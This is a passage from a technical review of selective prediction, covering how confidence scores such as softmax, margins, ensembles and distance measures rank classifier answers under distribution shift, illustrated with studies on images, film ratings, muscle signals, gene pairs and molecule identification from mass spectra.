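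At a threshold τ, the system accepts right answers with margins of τ or more and wrong answers with margins of −τ or less. It declines everything in between. If *F*(*m*) is the share of answers with a margin of at most *m*, then

selective accuracy at τ = (1 − *F*(τ)) / (*F*(−τ) + 1 − *F*(τ))

Their main theorem concerns margin distributions that are symmetric about their mean and "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of *F* is concave to the left of the mean. Bell curves and symmetric mixtures of two bell curves have this property. For such distributions, selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if full-coverage accuracy is at least 50%, and never rises if full-coverage accuracy is lower.

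If the distribution of margins is log-concave, each equal step further into a tail removes at least as large a fraction of the remaining answers as the step before. Raising the confidence threshold moves the cutoff by the same step in the tail of right answers and the tail of wrong answers. When the model is mostly right, the mean margin is above zero, so the wrong answers lie farther out in their tail and lose the larger fraction, which raises accuracy. When the model is mostly wrong, the right answers lie farther out and lose the larger fraction, so accuracy falls.

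The table applies this to two invented models whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. At full coverage, one model is right 70% of the time and the other 30%.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy of the 70% model | Selective accuracy of the 30% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 38% | 83% | 17% |
| 2 | 8% | 92% | 8% |

Abstention can help a model that is usually wrong, and the theorem doesn't contradict this. The theorem assumes symmetric margins, and a symmetric distribution with a mean below zero already makes wrong answers more confident, on average, than right ones. In the earlier worked example with 5% accuracy, right answers scored higher on average, so the margins were not symmetric and selective accuracy rose with the threshold. The number of classes also matters. A two-class model that is right less than half the time does worse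 than a coin toss, which suggests that something is misleading it, but a model that picks the right species out of 182 on 30% of photographs does far better than chance.

Jones and colleagues tested five datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the label. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people were women. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. At full coverage, the model classified fewer than half of the blond men correctly, and its accuracy on them fell further as the confidence threshold rose. Average accuracy over all portraits rose meanwhile, so someone who looked only at the average would have thought abstention was working.

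Results on the other four datasets were less extreme. On three of them, accuracy on the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth dataset, MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, lowering average coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy on the worst group from 65% to 75%, but accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues tested whether the worst groups were getting a fair share of the benefit. They compared each real system with a baseline that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but picked them at random, without regard to group. The real systems did worse than the baseline on the worst groups. The researchers found similar results with a second confidence score, based on how much a network's output varied when they randomly switched off some of its units.

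Training to minimize the loss on the worst group, instead of the average loss, did help. Accuracy at full coverage became more even across groups, and abstention then improved accuracy on the worst groups as well. However, this method requires group labels for the training data, and the ecologists can't supply those for a reserve they have no photographs of.

All of these groups appeared in the training data, even if only in small numbers, so the experiments are not direct evidence about entirely new domains. They do show how a model could fail in one. In one of the mixed cases, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with this condition already had a drainage tube, and the model did worst on those with fluid but no tube or other device. A clinic that mostly sees untreated patients would send the model many more such X-rays, so the curve for the worst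 group would matter more than the old average.

### The point at which more abstention stops helping

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that, for any shape of distribution, selective accuracy never falls as the confidence threshold rises if and only if there are no inversion zones. An inversion zone is a band between two thresholds where answers are more accurate than those above the higher threshold.

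The proof takes one step. Accuracy above the lower threshold is a weighted average of accuracy in the band and accuracy above the higher threshold, so removing the band lowers accuracy exactly when the band is more accurate than the predictions that remain. Doku acknowledges that the condition is straightforward and presents it mainly as a diagnostic to run on labelled data before deployment.

The ten photographs from the second reserve fail the test. The third and fourth most confident answers are both right, but only one of the top two is. Raising the threshold to exclude the third and fourth answers therefore lowers selective accuracy from 75% to 50%. With so few photographs this could be chance, but a large inversion of this kind would mean that the most confident answers are not the most reliable.

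Doku also gives a stricter condition, rank alignment, under which an input with higher confidence never has a lower chance of a right answer. This rules out inversion zones, but selective accuracy can rise without it, since small ranking errors can be harmless if the answers ranked above them are accurate enough. Suppose four equal groups of answers, from least to most confident, have accuracies of 20%, 60%, 50% and 90%. The middle two are out of order, yet selective accuracy still climbs from 55% to 67%, 70% and 90% as the system drops one group after another.

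Doku also ran a test on real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. The model predicted how a user would rate a film, and its confidence depended on how many ratings it had for that user and film. In one version, Doku trained the model on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones. In another, the test users were new, so confidence depended only on the number of ratings for the film. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the predictions that remain. In the last column, confidence is based on disagreement among five models instead of the number of ratings.

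| Predictions declined | Later ratings, count | New users, count | Later ratings, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.027 | 1.057 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.023 | 1.034 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.021 | 1.027 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.028 | 1.021 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.034 | 1.015 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.035 | 1.012 | 1.001 |

Every abstention reduced the error for new users, but for later ratings abstention helped only up to 10%, after which the error rose and eventually exceeded that of answering everything. Doku's explanation is that the count measures how much data the model has, which matters when data are scarce. The count doesn't measure whether a user's taste has since changed, so a user with hundreds of outdated ratings can look like a safe case.

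Updating the thresholds on recent ratings didn't help. At 15% abstention, the average error was 1.032 with updating and 1.028 without, because new thresholds don't change how the predictions are ranked. Ranking them by disagreement among five models worked much better, which shows that the problem was the old score and that ranking was still possible after the shift.

But the differences are small. Declining predictions at random gave errors between 1.024 and 1.028, so only the last two rises in the second column clearly exceed that range. Doku also notes that the evidence for failure comes mainly from this one dataset.

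The same paper shows that confidence can rank a model's answers well even when about two thirds of them are wrong. The model assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways and was right on 34.8% of them. Selective accuracy rose at every step as the confidence threshold increased, reaching 64% at 23% coverage, 86% at 8% and 98.6% at 0.9%, or about 90 stays. Doku describes no shift between training and test data here, so the result is little evidence of how well confidence would work at new hospitals.

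### What happens as the shift grows

If shift itself damages the ranking, the damage should grow with the shift. This is consistent with Rabanser and Papernot's finding that the gap to the perfect-ordering bound widened under shift in three settings. They sheared, rotated and moved the test points in their two-crescent problem. They also used CIFAR-10C, which applies artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at increasing levels of severity, and tested a tumour classifier on the Camelyon17 slides from a new hospital that Koh and colleagues also used. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs and that the classifiers become "over-confidently wrong".

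Their accuracy–coverage curves show that abstention recovers less of what is theoretically possible under a larger shift. They don't show how much of this is due to worse ranking, because the gap also depends on accuracy. For example, with the earlier score, whose AUROC for errors is 0.85, a model with 80% full-coverage accuracy falls about 4 percentage points short of the bound at 50% coverage. If accuracy drops to 50% and the score separates right from wrong answers just as well, the shortfall is about 23 points. Separating the two effects would require reporting the AUROC, or the whole ROC curve, at each level of shift.

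Some of the ranking may still hold after the shift. If the change between the reserves is a pure covariate shift and they produce many of the same kinds of photographs, a score that ranked those photographs well in the first reserve should also rank them well in the second. Jones and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which abstention improved accuracy outside the training distribution, and abstaining with the five-model score also improved accuracy on later film ratings.

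The mechanisms of overconfidence are therefore a reason to distrust confidence scores, but they are not enough to predict how a particular score will perform at a particular site. The ecologists would need labelled photographs from the second reserve to look for inversion zones there. A check using only photographs from the first reserve could find none, since those photographs would include no dholes.

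## Which confidence scores rank answers best on unfamiliar data?

Changing the confidence score changes which answers a system accepts, even if the classifier stays the same. Some scores use only the network's final outputs. Others use disagreement between networks, distance from the training data, or a record of earlier mistakes. Each is useful on new data only if it still tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

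### Scores from the network's outputs

The usual score, maximum softmax probability, is the largest probability that softmax computes from the logits. The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest. Suppose the ecologists' classifier has only four classes and gives these logits for two photographs.

| Photograph | Fox | Badger | Hare | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
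| B | 5 | 3.8 | −2 | −2 |

In photograph A, the fox's logit is 2 higher than that of each of the other three species, so the softmax score is 1/(1 + 3e⁻²) = 0.71 and the margin is 2. In photograph B, the top species leads one species by 1.2 and the other two by 7, so the softmax score is 1/(1 + e⁻¹·² + 2e⁻⁷) = 0.77 and the margin is 1.2. A system that ranks by softmax score accepts B first, while one that ranks by margin accepts A first.

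The softmax score depends on the total weight of all the rivals, while the margin depends only on the closest one. The margin therefore has an advantage if a network leaves too much probability on species it scores as very unlikely, but softmax has the advantage if those small probabilities help show whether the answer is correct.

Two more scores keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The first is the maximum logit, which is 5 for both photographs. The second is the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which is 5.34 for A and 5.26 for B. The energy score equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of the softmax score, so if two photographs have the same top logit, the one whose other logits are higher gets the higher energy score. This may be tolerable for finding photographs with weak evidence for every species, but it is an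 odd way to find likely mistakes.

### What calibration can and cannot reorder

Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores does not change which answers the system accepts at a given coverage. If recalibration replaces each score *s* with φ(*s*), where φ is strictly increasing, a threshold of φ(τ) accepts the same answers as τ did on the original scores.

A calibration function that is flat in places can worsen the ranking. Histogram binning, for example, gives every score within a range the same value, so the system has to choose among tied answers at random. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it for selective prediction.

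Temperature scaling is different because it acts on the logits. If *g*_j is the gap between the top logit and the logit of class *j*, the softmax score at temperature *T* is

1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−*g*_j/*T*) over all other classes)

With two classes, there is only one gap between logits, so changing the temperature cannot change how answers rank. With more classes, a lower temperature gives the second-highest class more weight relative to the classes below it. At *T* = 0.5, photograph A scores 0.95 and photograph B scores 0.92, which reverses their order. Both margins double, so the order by margin stays the same.

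Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) prove in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that the order softmax scores give approaches the order margin scores give as the temperature falls towards zero. They also point out that logits have no natural scale. A researcher could therefore make softmax look better or worse at ranking by rescaling the logits, without changing any predictions.

Temperature scaling often reorders answers only slightly. On the image set CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that it improved calibration but left the gap to perfect ordering almost unchanged. However, Cattelan and Silva found a large effect on EfficientNet-V2-XL, the ImageNet classifier whose selective risk never fell below 5% with its original score. They measured ranking with a normalized area, which is 0 for a perfect score and 1 for a random one. The softmax score had an area of 0.44. Tuning the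 temperature for calibration reduced the area to 0.35, and tuning for ranking reduced it to 0.20. The margin reached 0.19 without tuning.

On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, softmax scored 0.18 and the margin was slightly worse at 0.21. Of the 84 ImageNet classifiers that Cattelan and Silva tested, 58 gained noticeably from a better confidence score. Those 58 tended to be underconfident, although the usual worry is overconfidence. Common training methods that soften the labels may be responsible, but Cattelan and Silva had not confirmed this.

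### Ensembles, dropout and evidential networks

A deep ensemble averages the softmax probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar average from one network by running it many times, with a random selection of its units switched off on each run. The confidence score is often the negative entropy of the average, Σ *p*_k log *p*_k, which is highest when one class has all the probability. If one of two networks puts all its probability on "fox" and the other puts all of it on "badger", the average is split evenly and confidence is low. Both methods assume that the predictions tend to differ when they are wrong, which fails if the networks have all learned the same misleading pattern.

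An evidential network makes a single pass and produces a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. With *K* classes and total evidence *E*, its uncertainty is *K*/(*K* + *E*). This is 1 when there is no evidence, so the network can indicate "none of these" in a way that softmax can't. But the formula ignores how the evidence is divided. With five classes, a tie of 50 units each for "fox" and "badger" has an uncertainty of 0.05, so it ranks as safer than 20 units for "fox" alone, which has an uncertainty of 0.20.

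In *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition*, Aydoğan and Cantürk (2026) compared these methods on people absent from the training data. The model had to tell four hand gestures and rest apart using muscle signals from a single electrode on the forearm. For each of 83 people, they trained the model on the other 82, tested it on the person left out, and kept the half of that person's signals that the model classified most confidently.

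| Confidence score | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy or probability, one network | 51.1% | 68.3% |
| Dropout, 30 passes | 51.3% | 68.3% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 51.3% | 68.1% |
| Evidential | 51.0% | 39.5% |

Dropout and the ensemble ranked answers no better than one ordinary network. The evidential score ranked them worse than chance, since the half it declined must have been right about 62% of the time. Better calibration also did not bring better ranking. Softmax confidence was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points and dropout by 16.3, yet both gave the same selective accuracy.

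The rise to 68% came mainly from the rest signals, which were easy to recognize. At half coverage, the dropout system accepted 97.5% of the rest signals and was right on 99.7% of those. Without the rest class, its accuracy rose only from 39.5% to 46.5%, although the results for the separate gestures imply that the second figure should be about 48.5%. Only 26% of its answers on the accepted wrist-flexion signals were right. A system that mostly recognizes rest would be of little use for controlling a prosthetic hand.

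Aydoğan and Cantürk then repeated the dropout test on 40 people from another dataset, recorded with a different electrode position. Accuracy was 34.1% at full coverage and 36.9% at half coverage. The model was close to maximum uncertainty on nearly everything, so its scores differed too little to rank the answers well.

### Distance from the training data

Distance scores compare an input's features with those of the training data. The features are usually the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The simplest distance score is minus the distance from the input to its *k*-th nearest training example. The Mahalanobis score uses the nearest class average instead:

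the largest value, over all classes *k*, of −(*z* − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_k)

Here *z* is the feature vector of the input, μ_k is the average feature vector for class *k*, and Σ describes how the features vary within classes. A difference counts for less in a direction where the features normally vary a lot. The formula suits classes that form Gaussian clusters of the same shape.

Both scores rely on errors becoming more common farther from the training data. Neither measures whether the classifier did well on the nearby examples. For example, a fox in mist may be far from all the training examples even though the classifier recognizes it, while a dhole may be close to the foxes.

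Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use the classifier's record on those examples. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about choosing between two explanations of an observation. Here the explanations are that the classifier's answer is right and that it is wrong. Let *p*_c(*x*) be the density at *x* of inputs that the classifier gets right, and *p*_w(*x*) the density of those it gets wrong. The lemma implies that, for any fixed share of right answers accepted, the rule that accepts the fewest wrong ones is to answer when

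*p*_c(*x*)/*p*_w(*x*) ≥ γ

for some cut-off γ. This leads to the same ideal ranking as before. If *q* is the correctness probability for an input and *a* is full-coverage accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = [*p*_c(*x*)/*p*_w(*x*)]·[*a*/(1 − *a*)]

The last factor is the same for every input, so sorting by the likelihood ratio gives the same order as sorting by the probability of being correct. If the maximum softmax probability equalled that probability, it would already be optimal. The ratio is useful because it suggests another way to estimate the ideal order when softmax probabilities are poor.

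To make the estimate, Heng and Soh run the classifier on labelled training data and separate the examples it classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. Their Δ-Mahalanobis score is the Mahalanobis score relative to the correctly classified group minus the score relative to the misclassified group. Their Δ-nearest-neighbour score is the average log distance to the nearest misclassified examples minus the average log distance to the nearest correctly classified ones.

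Suppose a photograph is 2 units from the examples the model classified correctly and 4 from those it misclassified. Its Δ-nearest-neighbour score is log(4/2) = 0.69. A photograph that is 20 and 40 units away gets the same score, because only the ratio matters. The ordinary nearest-neighbour score would rank the second photograph far below the first. Using the Δ score therefore avoids rejecting an answer merely because its input is unfamiliar, but the score can also be high for a photograph that resembles nothing in either group.

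The optimality proof uses the densities of inputs in deployment, but those densities are estimated from training data. This mismatch need not matter under a pure covariate shift, because each input keeps the same probability of being answered correctly, so the ideal ranking doesn't change. But that ranking can be learned only for the kinds of input in the training data. A network that fits its training set almost perfectly also makes few mistakes there from which to estimate *p*_w.

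### Likelihood ratios and margins under shift

Heng and Soh tested these scores on images and reviews. The table gives the normalized area, where lower is better. The first two columns show results for CLIP, which matches images with written labels, and EVA, a supervised classifier, on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same classes. In the last column, a language model predicts the star ratings of Amazon reviews, including reviews by new users.

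| Confidence score | Sketches, CLIP | Sketches, EVA | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Logit margin | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Energy | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Δ-Mahalanobis | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Δ-nearest neighbour | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Δ-nearest neighbour plus margin | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

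Using the record of right and wrong answers improved both distance scores in every column. The improvement over the simple margin was much smaller, and on reviews the margin was no better than softmax. On sketches, the Mahalanobis score did better than softmax with EVA but worse with CLIP, so which score works better can depend on the network even when the images are the same.

The best results also need labelled data. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with CLIP, the combined score had a normalized area of 0.187 when Heng and Soh used all their labelled examples. With about one example per class, it was 0.245, almost the same as the 0.246 for the margin alone.

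A more serious limitation is that the test sets mix familiar and shifted inputs. If a classifier is more accurate on photographs than on sketches, a score can perform well by ranking photographs above sketches, even if it doesn't rank right answers above wrong ones among the sketches. The ecologists need a score that ranks answers well within the second reserve.

Liang and colleagues included the wildlife camera images from the WILDS benchmark in their study. About 84% of the test images came from cameras that were absent from the training data. They tested the logit margin and a geometric margin, which divides each logit by the length of its class's weight vector before taking the difference between the two largest results. The division removes an advantage that a class may have only because its weights are large.

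They reported selective risk averaged over all coverages, and over coverages up to 10%. The second figure says more about small, highly confident subsets.

| Confidence score | ImageNet with corrupted images, up to 10% coverage | Wildlife cameras, up to 10% coverage | Wildlife cameras, all coverages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 4.5% | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Logit margin | 0.2% | 1.8% | 10.0% |
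| Geometric margin | 0.4% | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.2% | 8.2% | 10.7% |
| Energy | 12.8% | 36.1% | 34.4% |

On ImageNet, the margin scores nearly eliminated errors among the most confident answers. On wildlife images they had no such advantage, and softmax was slightly better at low coverage. Ecologists who chose a score based on the ImageNet results would have gained nothing by switching to a margin score, but they would have avoided the energy score's very poor results.

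Liang and colleagues use a synthetic problem, in which four classes form clusters in a plane, to explain when margins should help. The geometric margin rejects points near the boundaries between classes. It works well under a small disturbance because most errors lie near those boundaries. A large disturbance mixes points from different classes and leaves many errors deep inside the wrong region, so the geometric margin loses its advantage at high coverage. Liang and colleagues consider this case less of a concern, because someone with such a poor classifier should improve it before considering abstention. That advice is sensible, but it means their argument for margins does not extend to models that are usually wrong.

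### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

Distance scores are particularly weak when a new input combines familiar parts. Gao (2026), in *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, studied models that predict how activating two genes at once will change the activity of thousands of others. The training data included each gene on its own but not the pair. Such a pair can score as close to the training data even though nobody has measured how the two genes interact.

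Gao's alternative, additive disagreement, is the average absolute difference between the model's prediction and δ_A + δ_B, where δ_A and δ_B are the measured effects of each gene alone. A large value means the model predicts a strong interaction without direct evidence for it.

The table gives the results for GEARS, a neural network that uses graphs of related genes. The 75 test predictions cover 25 gene pairs in each of three random splits of the data. For each row, Gao declined the half of the predictions that the score rated riskiest.

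| Score used to decline half the predictions | Average error on the rest | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None, all predictions kept | 0.0336 | |
| Additive disagreement | 0.0207 | −38% |
| Size of the predicted effect | 0.0208 | −38% |
| Variance across three networks | 0.0277 | −17% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.0282 | −16% |
| Random choice | 0.0316 | −6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.0360 | +7% |
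| Dissimilarity to the nearest training example | 0.0432 | +29% |

Random choice should not reduce error on average, so its 6% reduction shows how much chance can affect results with so few predictions. The 7% rise in error with Mahalanobis distance is therefore weak evidence that using this score makes error worse, but it clearly didn't help.

Additive disagreement worked so well partly because GEARS's predictions were so poor. The additive calculation alone had an average error of 0.0142, lower than that of GEARS even after GEARS had declined half the pairs. GEARS did not beat it on any of the 75 predictions, so a user would have done better to add up the effects and not use GEARS at all. If two genes don't interact, additive disagreement equals the model's error. The disagreement and the error will still be close when the model's predicted interactions are mostly noise.

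Ridge regression, a simple linear method, is a fairer test because it beat the additive calculation on 60 of the 75 predictions. Disagreement was still informative for ridge regression, but its rank correlation with error was 0.53, compared with 0.98 for GEARS. Gao found positive correlations for every model on both datasets of gene pairs.

However, the score is undefined if nobody has measured one of the genes separately. Its performance also depends on which genes are used to measure error. Its AUROC for finding GEARS's worst predictions was 0.99 when Gao measured error over all genes, but 0.62 over the 20 genes that changed most in each pair.

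### A second model that predicts errors

Engineers can train a second model to find a classifier's mistakes instead of choosing a formula for confidence. They run the classifier on labelled photographs that it did not train on, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the second model to predict the mark from the classifier's internal features. The second model can combine many sources of information and rank the answers in any order. This method relies on mistakes in use resembling the ones in the second model's training data.

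Rabanser and Papernot connect this method to a test of the original score. If no second model can predict a classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence score has little ranking error left to remove. The test applies only to data like the second model's training data. An error predictor trained on data from the first reserve may learn that the classifier confuses foxes with badgers at dusk, but it would have no examples of dholes.

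Extra training does not guarantee a better score, even on familiar data. Cattelan and Silva cite a study in which classifiers trained to produce their own abstention score performed better when the researchers ignored that score and used softmax probability instead.

### Does the best score stay the best?

Some evidence suggests that a score's advantage on familiar data can survive a shift. Cattelan and Silva tuned a score on 5,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs. The score is the largest logit after subtracting the average logit and dividing by a measure of the logits' overall size. Across their 84 classifiers, its improvement over softmax was similar on a newly collected set of photographs. For the ResNet-50 classifier, which was 81% accurate on clean images, the advantage also carried over to artificially corrupted images. At the second of five corruption levels, its accuracy fell to 59%.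 To get back to 81% by abstaining, the classifier could answer 52% of the images with softmax and 59% with the tuned score.

At the fourth level, the classifier was right on only 38% of the images, but at least one score still allowed about 25% coverage at 81% accuracy. A perfect score would have allowed 47% coverage at the same accuracy. The thresholds behind these figures were set using the test labels, so the figures show how well the scores ranked the answers rather than what a user could have achieved without labels. The shifts were also mild in that the classes and the task stayed the same.

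Gao's results are less reassuring about distance scores. For ridge regression, the correlation between nearest-neighbour distance and error was 0.35 on one dataset of gene pairs and −0.47 on the other. On the second dataset, declining the most distant 20% of predictions raised the average error of the rest by 12%. Gao also tested single genes that were absent from training, which is closer to what distance scores are meant to detect. The same rule cut error by about 12% for two of the five models but slightly raised it for two others.

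A score can rank answers well on familiar data because of a correlation that doesn't hold elsewhere. Suppose the photographs from the first reserve that are farthest from the training average were mostly taken at night, when the classifier makes more mistakes. Distance from the average would then be a good sign of error. But if the second reserve is misty all day, every photograph there may be far from the average, and distance would no longer separate the difficult ones from the easy ones.

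The choice of score should therefore depend on the expected shift. When the classes stay the same but the conditions change, softmax and the margin have the broadest support, and adding a likelihood-ratio score may improve them slightly. When the data come from new people, the muscle-signal results don't justify the extra computation for dropout or an ensemble. When familiar parts appear in new combinations, disagreement with a simple model has the best support, unless the simple model is already the better predictor.

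Liang and colleagues tested confidence scores on new classes by adding photographs of unknown objects to ImageNet. The margin and nearest-neighbour distance did best, with average risks of 1.0% and 1.2% at coverages up to 10%, compared with 13% for softmax and 27% for energy. But about three quarters of the photographs in the combined set showed known classes, and the classifier was highly accurate on those. With a weak classifier and mostly unfamiliar animals, the ecologists could not assume the same ranking. They would have to compare the scores on labelled photographs from the second reserve.

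## Have reliable subsets been found in tasks where most predictions are wrong?

Researchers have found reliable subsets in tasks where most predictions are wrong, but the subsets are small. In the clearest example, a chemistry system identified the right molecule for about 17% of its inputs overall, but was right 94% of the time on the 1.8% of inputs where it was most confident. Studies of how small molecules bind to proteins are a useful comparison, although most of those predictions are right.

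### Identifying a molecule from its spectrum

A tandem mass spectrometer weighs a molecule, breaks it apart and weighs the pieces. The resulting spectrum lists the mass and amount of each piece. Chemists use spectra to look for pollutants or signs of disease, but they can match only about 10% of the signals they detect to a molecular structure. Reference libraries cover few of the possible molecules, and molecules made of the same atoms in different arrangements can produce almost identical spectra.

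In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) studied systems that identify a molecule from its spectrum by searching a chemical database. A neural network first uses the spectrum to predict the molecule's fingerprint, a list of 4,096 probabilities, each for the presence of one substructure. The system then collects up to 256 candidate molecules with the same chemical formula and chooses the one whose fingerprint is most similar to the prediction.

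The test data came from MassSpecGym, a benchmark whose test molecules differ substantially from its training molecules. Roughly speaking, matching a test molecule to its nearest training molecule would require deleting at least ten bonds across the two structures. The test set contains 17,556 spectra of 2,998 molecules.

An ensemble of five transformer networks ranked the right molecule first for 17.4% of the spectra and in the top 20 for 57.0%. An ensemble of five simpler networks did so for 13.1% and 47.6%. Some of these errors may come from spectra that fit several molecules equally well rather than from unfamiliar molecules.

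### Why match scores failed

The match between the top candidate and the spectrum, which is the obvious confidence score, separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance in *High-confidence structural annotation of metabolites absent from spectral libraries* (Hoffmann, Nothias and colleagues, 2021). The paper tested four search programs on compounds from a 2016 contest, and the AUROC for errors was between 0.40 and 0.55.

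A match score can rank the candidates for one spectrum well and still be a poor guide to whether the top candidate is correct. There are many wrong candidates, and the best of them may match the spectrum very well. If the correct molecule is missing from the database, the top candidate is always wrong, however high its score.

Hoffmann and colleagues built a confidence score called COSMIC on top of CSI:FingerID, one of the four programs. COSMIC uses a separate linear classifier to predict which of the program's answers are right, without changing them. The classifier's inputs include the match score, the lead over the runner-up and the number of candidates. On the contest data, COSMIC's AUROC was 0.82. It picked out 57 right answers from 123 spectra at an error rate below 10%.

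The classifier's first version learned some implausible rules, such as lowering its confidence when the match score was higher. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore decided in advance whether each input should raise or lower confidence and constrained the classifier to match. This is a sensible precaution for a model used on unfamiliar data, since an implausible rule is more likely than a plausible one to be an accident of the training set.

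In a larger test, they kept every test structure out of both models' training data, although closely related structures could remain. CSI:FingerID was right for 35% to 49% of the spectra, depending on the measurement settings and the noise they added. The database did not contain the right molecule for 23% of the spectra. In one of these settings, 142 of the 151 most confident answers were right, which is a selective accuracy of 94% at about 4% coverage.

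All nine wrong answers closely resembled the true molecules, and in seven cases the true molecule was missing from the database. A chemist might still learn about the structure from these answers, but only by treating them as clues rather than identifications.

The raw match score did much better when the training data included test structures, because those structures often received high scores. The score therefore partly reflected whether a structure had appeared in training. In that easier test, about 73% of the structures were in the training data, and COSMIC identified 1,701 of 3,013 compounds at an error rate of 5%.

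### Which scores work on unfamiliar molecules

Jürgens and colleagues measured confidence at three points in the search: the spectrum's internal features, the predicted fingerprint and the ranking of candidates.

For the features, they used nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance from the training data. For the fingerprint, they added up the uncertainty in all 4,096 probabilities. For the ranking, they used softmax with a temperature of 0.003 to turn the candidates' similarity scores into probabilities. At that temperature, a small difference in similarity produces a large difference in probability. If there are only two candidates, with similarities of 0.90 and 0.89, the first gets a probability of 97%.

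The table gives the normalized area for the ensemble of simpler networks, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. An answer counts as right in the middle column if the top candidate is correct, and in the last column if the correct molecule is among the top 20.

| Confidence score | Top candidate | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average candidate probabilities | 0.35 | 0.36 |
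| Highest candidate probability | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Lead over the runner-up | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Disagreement among the five networks | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Stability of the ranking across networks | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Number of candidates | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Entropy of the fingerprint | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The scores based on the ranking worked, while those based on the fingerprint or on distance were close to useless. The fingerprint's uncertainty doesn't account for how far the top candidate scores above the others, which is what matters. A network may predict almost every substructure with high confidence when two candidates share them all, or predict many with low confidence when only one candidate is remotely plausible.

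Jürgens and colleagues conclude that uncertainty should be measured at the level of the error that matters. To test the reverse case, they judged the system on how closely it predicted the fingerprint itself. Fingerprint entropy then performed well, with a normalized area of 0.37 (lower is better). But the area rose to 0.82 when they rounded each probability to a yes or no before comparing it with the truth. Fingerprint entropy had mostly measured how close the probabilities were to zero or one, so this half of the argument is weaker.

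The five networks' disagreement was less informative than the overall spread of candidate probabilities, which also includes each network's own uncertainty. For the transformers, the highest candidate probability ranked top answers slightly better than entropy did (0.36 against 0.37, where lower is better). The ensemble mainly improved accuracy, from an average of 14.8% for a single transformer to 17.4% for all five together.

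Jürgens and colleagues also tried a method similar to COSMIC, training a model to predict which answers were right from about a dozen scores and features. It did not improve the ranking of top answers for either type of network, but for top-20 lists it reduced the normalized area from 0.32 to about 0.28 for both. COSMIC's large improvement came from adding information about rival candidates to a match score that lacked it. Candidate probabilities already contain much of that information, so a trained score had less to add.

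### How small is the reliable subset?

Jürgens and colleagues split the test set in half. They used one half to set a threshold with an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk, which searched for the largest subset whose true error rate was below a chosen target with 99.9% confidence. They then measured coverage and accuracy on the other half.

The algorithm tries up to 14 thresholds on the 8,778 spectra in the first half. It divides the permitted 0.1% chance of failure among them, so that trying several thresholds doesn't invalidate the guarantee. For a target error rate of 10%, even a subset with no errors would need *n* answers such that

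0.9ⁿ < 0.001/14

The smallest such *n* is 91, or about 1% of the spectra. Any errors would raise the number further.

The table shows results for the transformers' top answers. The last two columns are calculated from the reported coverages and error rates. The final column shows the accuracy of the answers each row adds to the row above.

| Target error rate | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Share of all right answers accepted | Accuracy of added answers |
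|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none found | | | |
| 15% | 1.8% | 94% | 10% | 94% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 87% | 26% | 83% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 75% | 38% | 59% |
| 40% | 13.1% | 61% | 46% | 33% |
| 50% | 18.3% | 52% | 55% | 30% |

The first accepted subset contains about 158 spectra, and the predictions for nine of them were wrong. That is an error rate of 5.7%, but the rate is only guaranteed to be below 15%, because the subset is small and the required confidence is high. A score that perfectly separated right predictions from wrong ones could have accepted 17.4% of the spectra without error. The actual score rejected most of the right predictions along with the wrong ones, but such a low error rate is still a substantial achievement when more than four in five predictions are wrong.

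The guarantee assumes that the spectra are independent, but the test set has about six spectra per molecule. Predictions for spectra of the same molecule are likely to be right or wrong together, so 158 accepted spectra may provide much less evidence than 158 different molecules would. The method also used thousands of labelled spectra from the unfamiliar molecules, so the result doesn't show whether a threshold chosen on familiar molecules would meet the guarantee.

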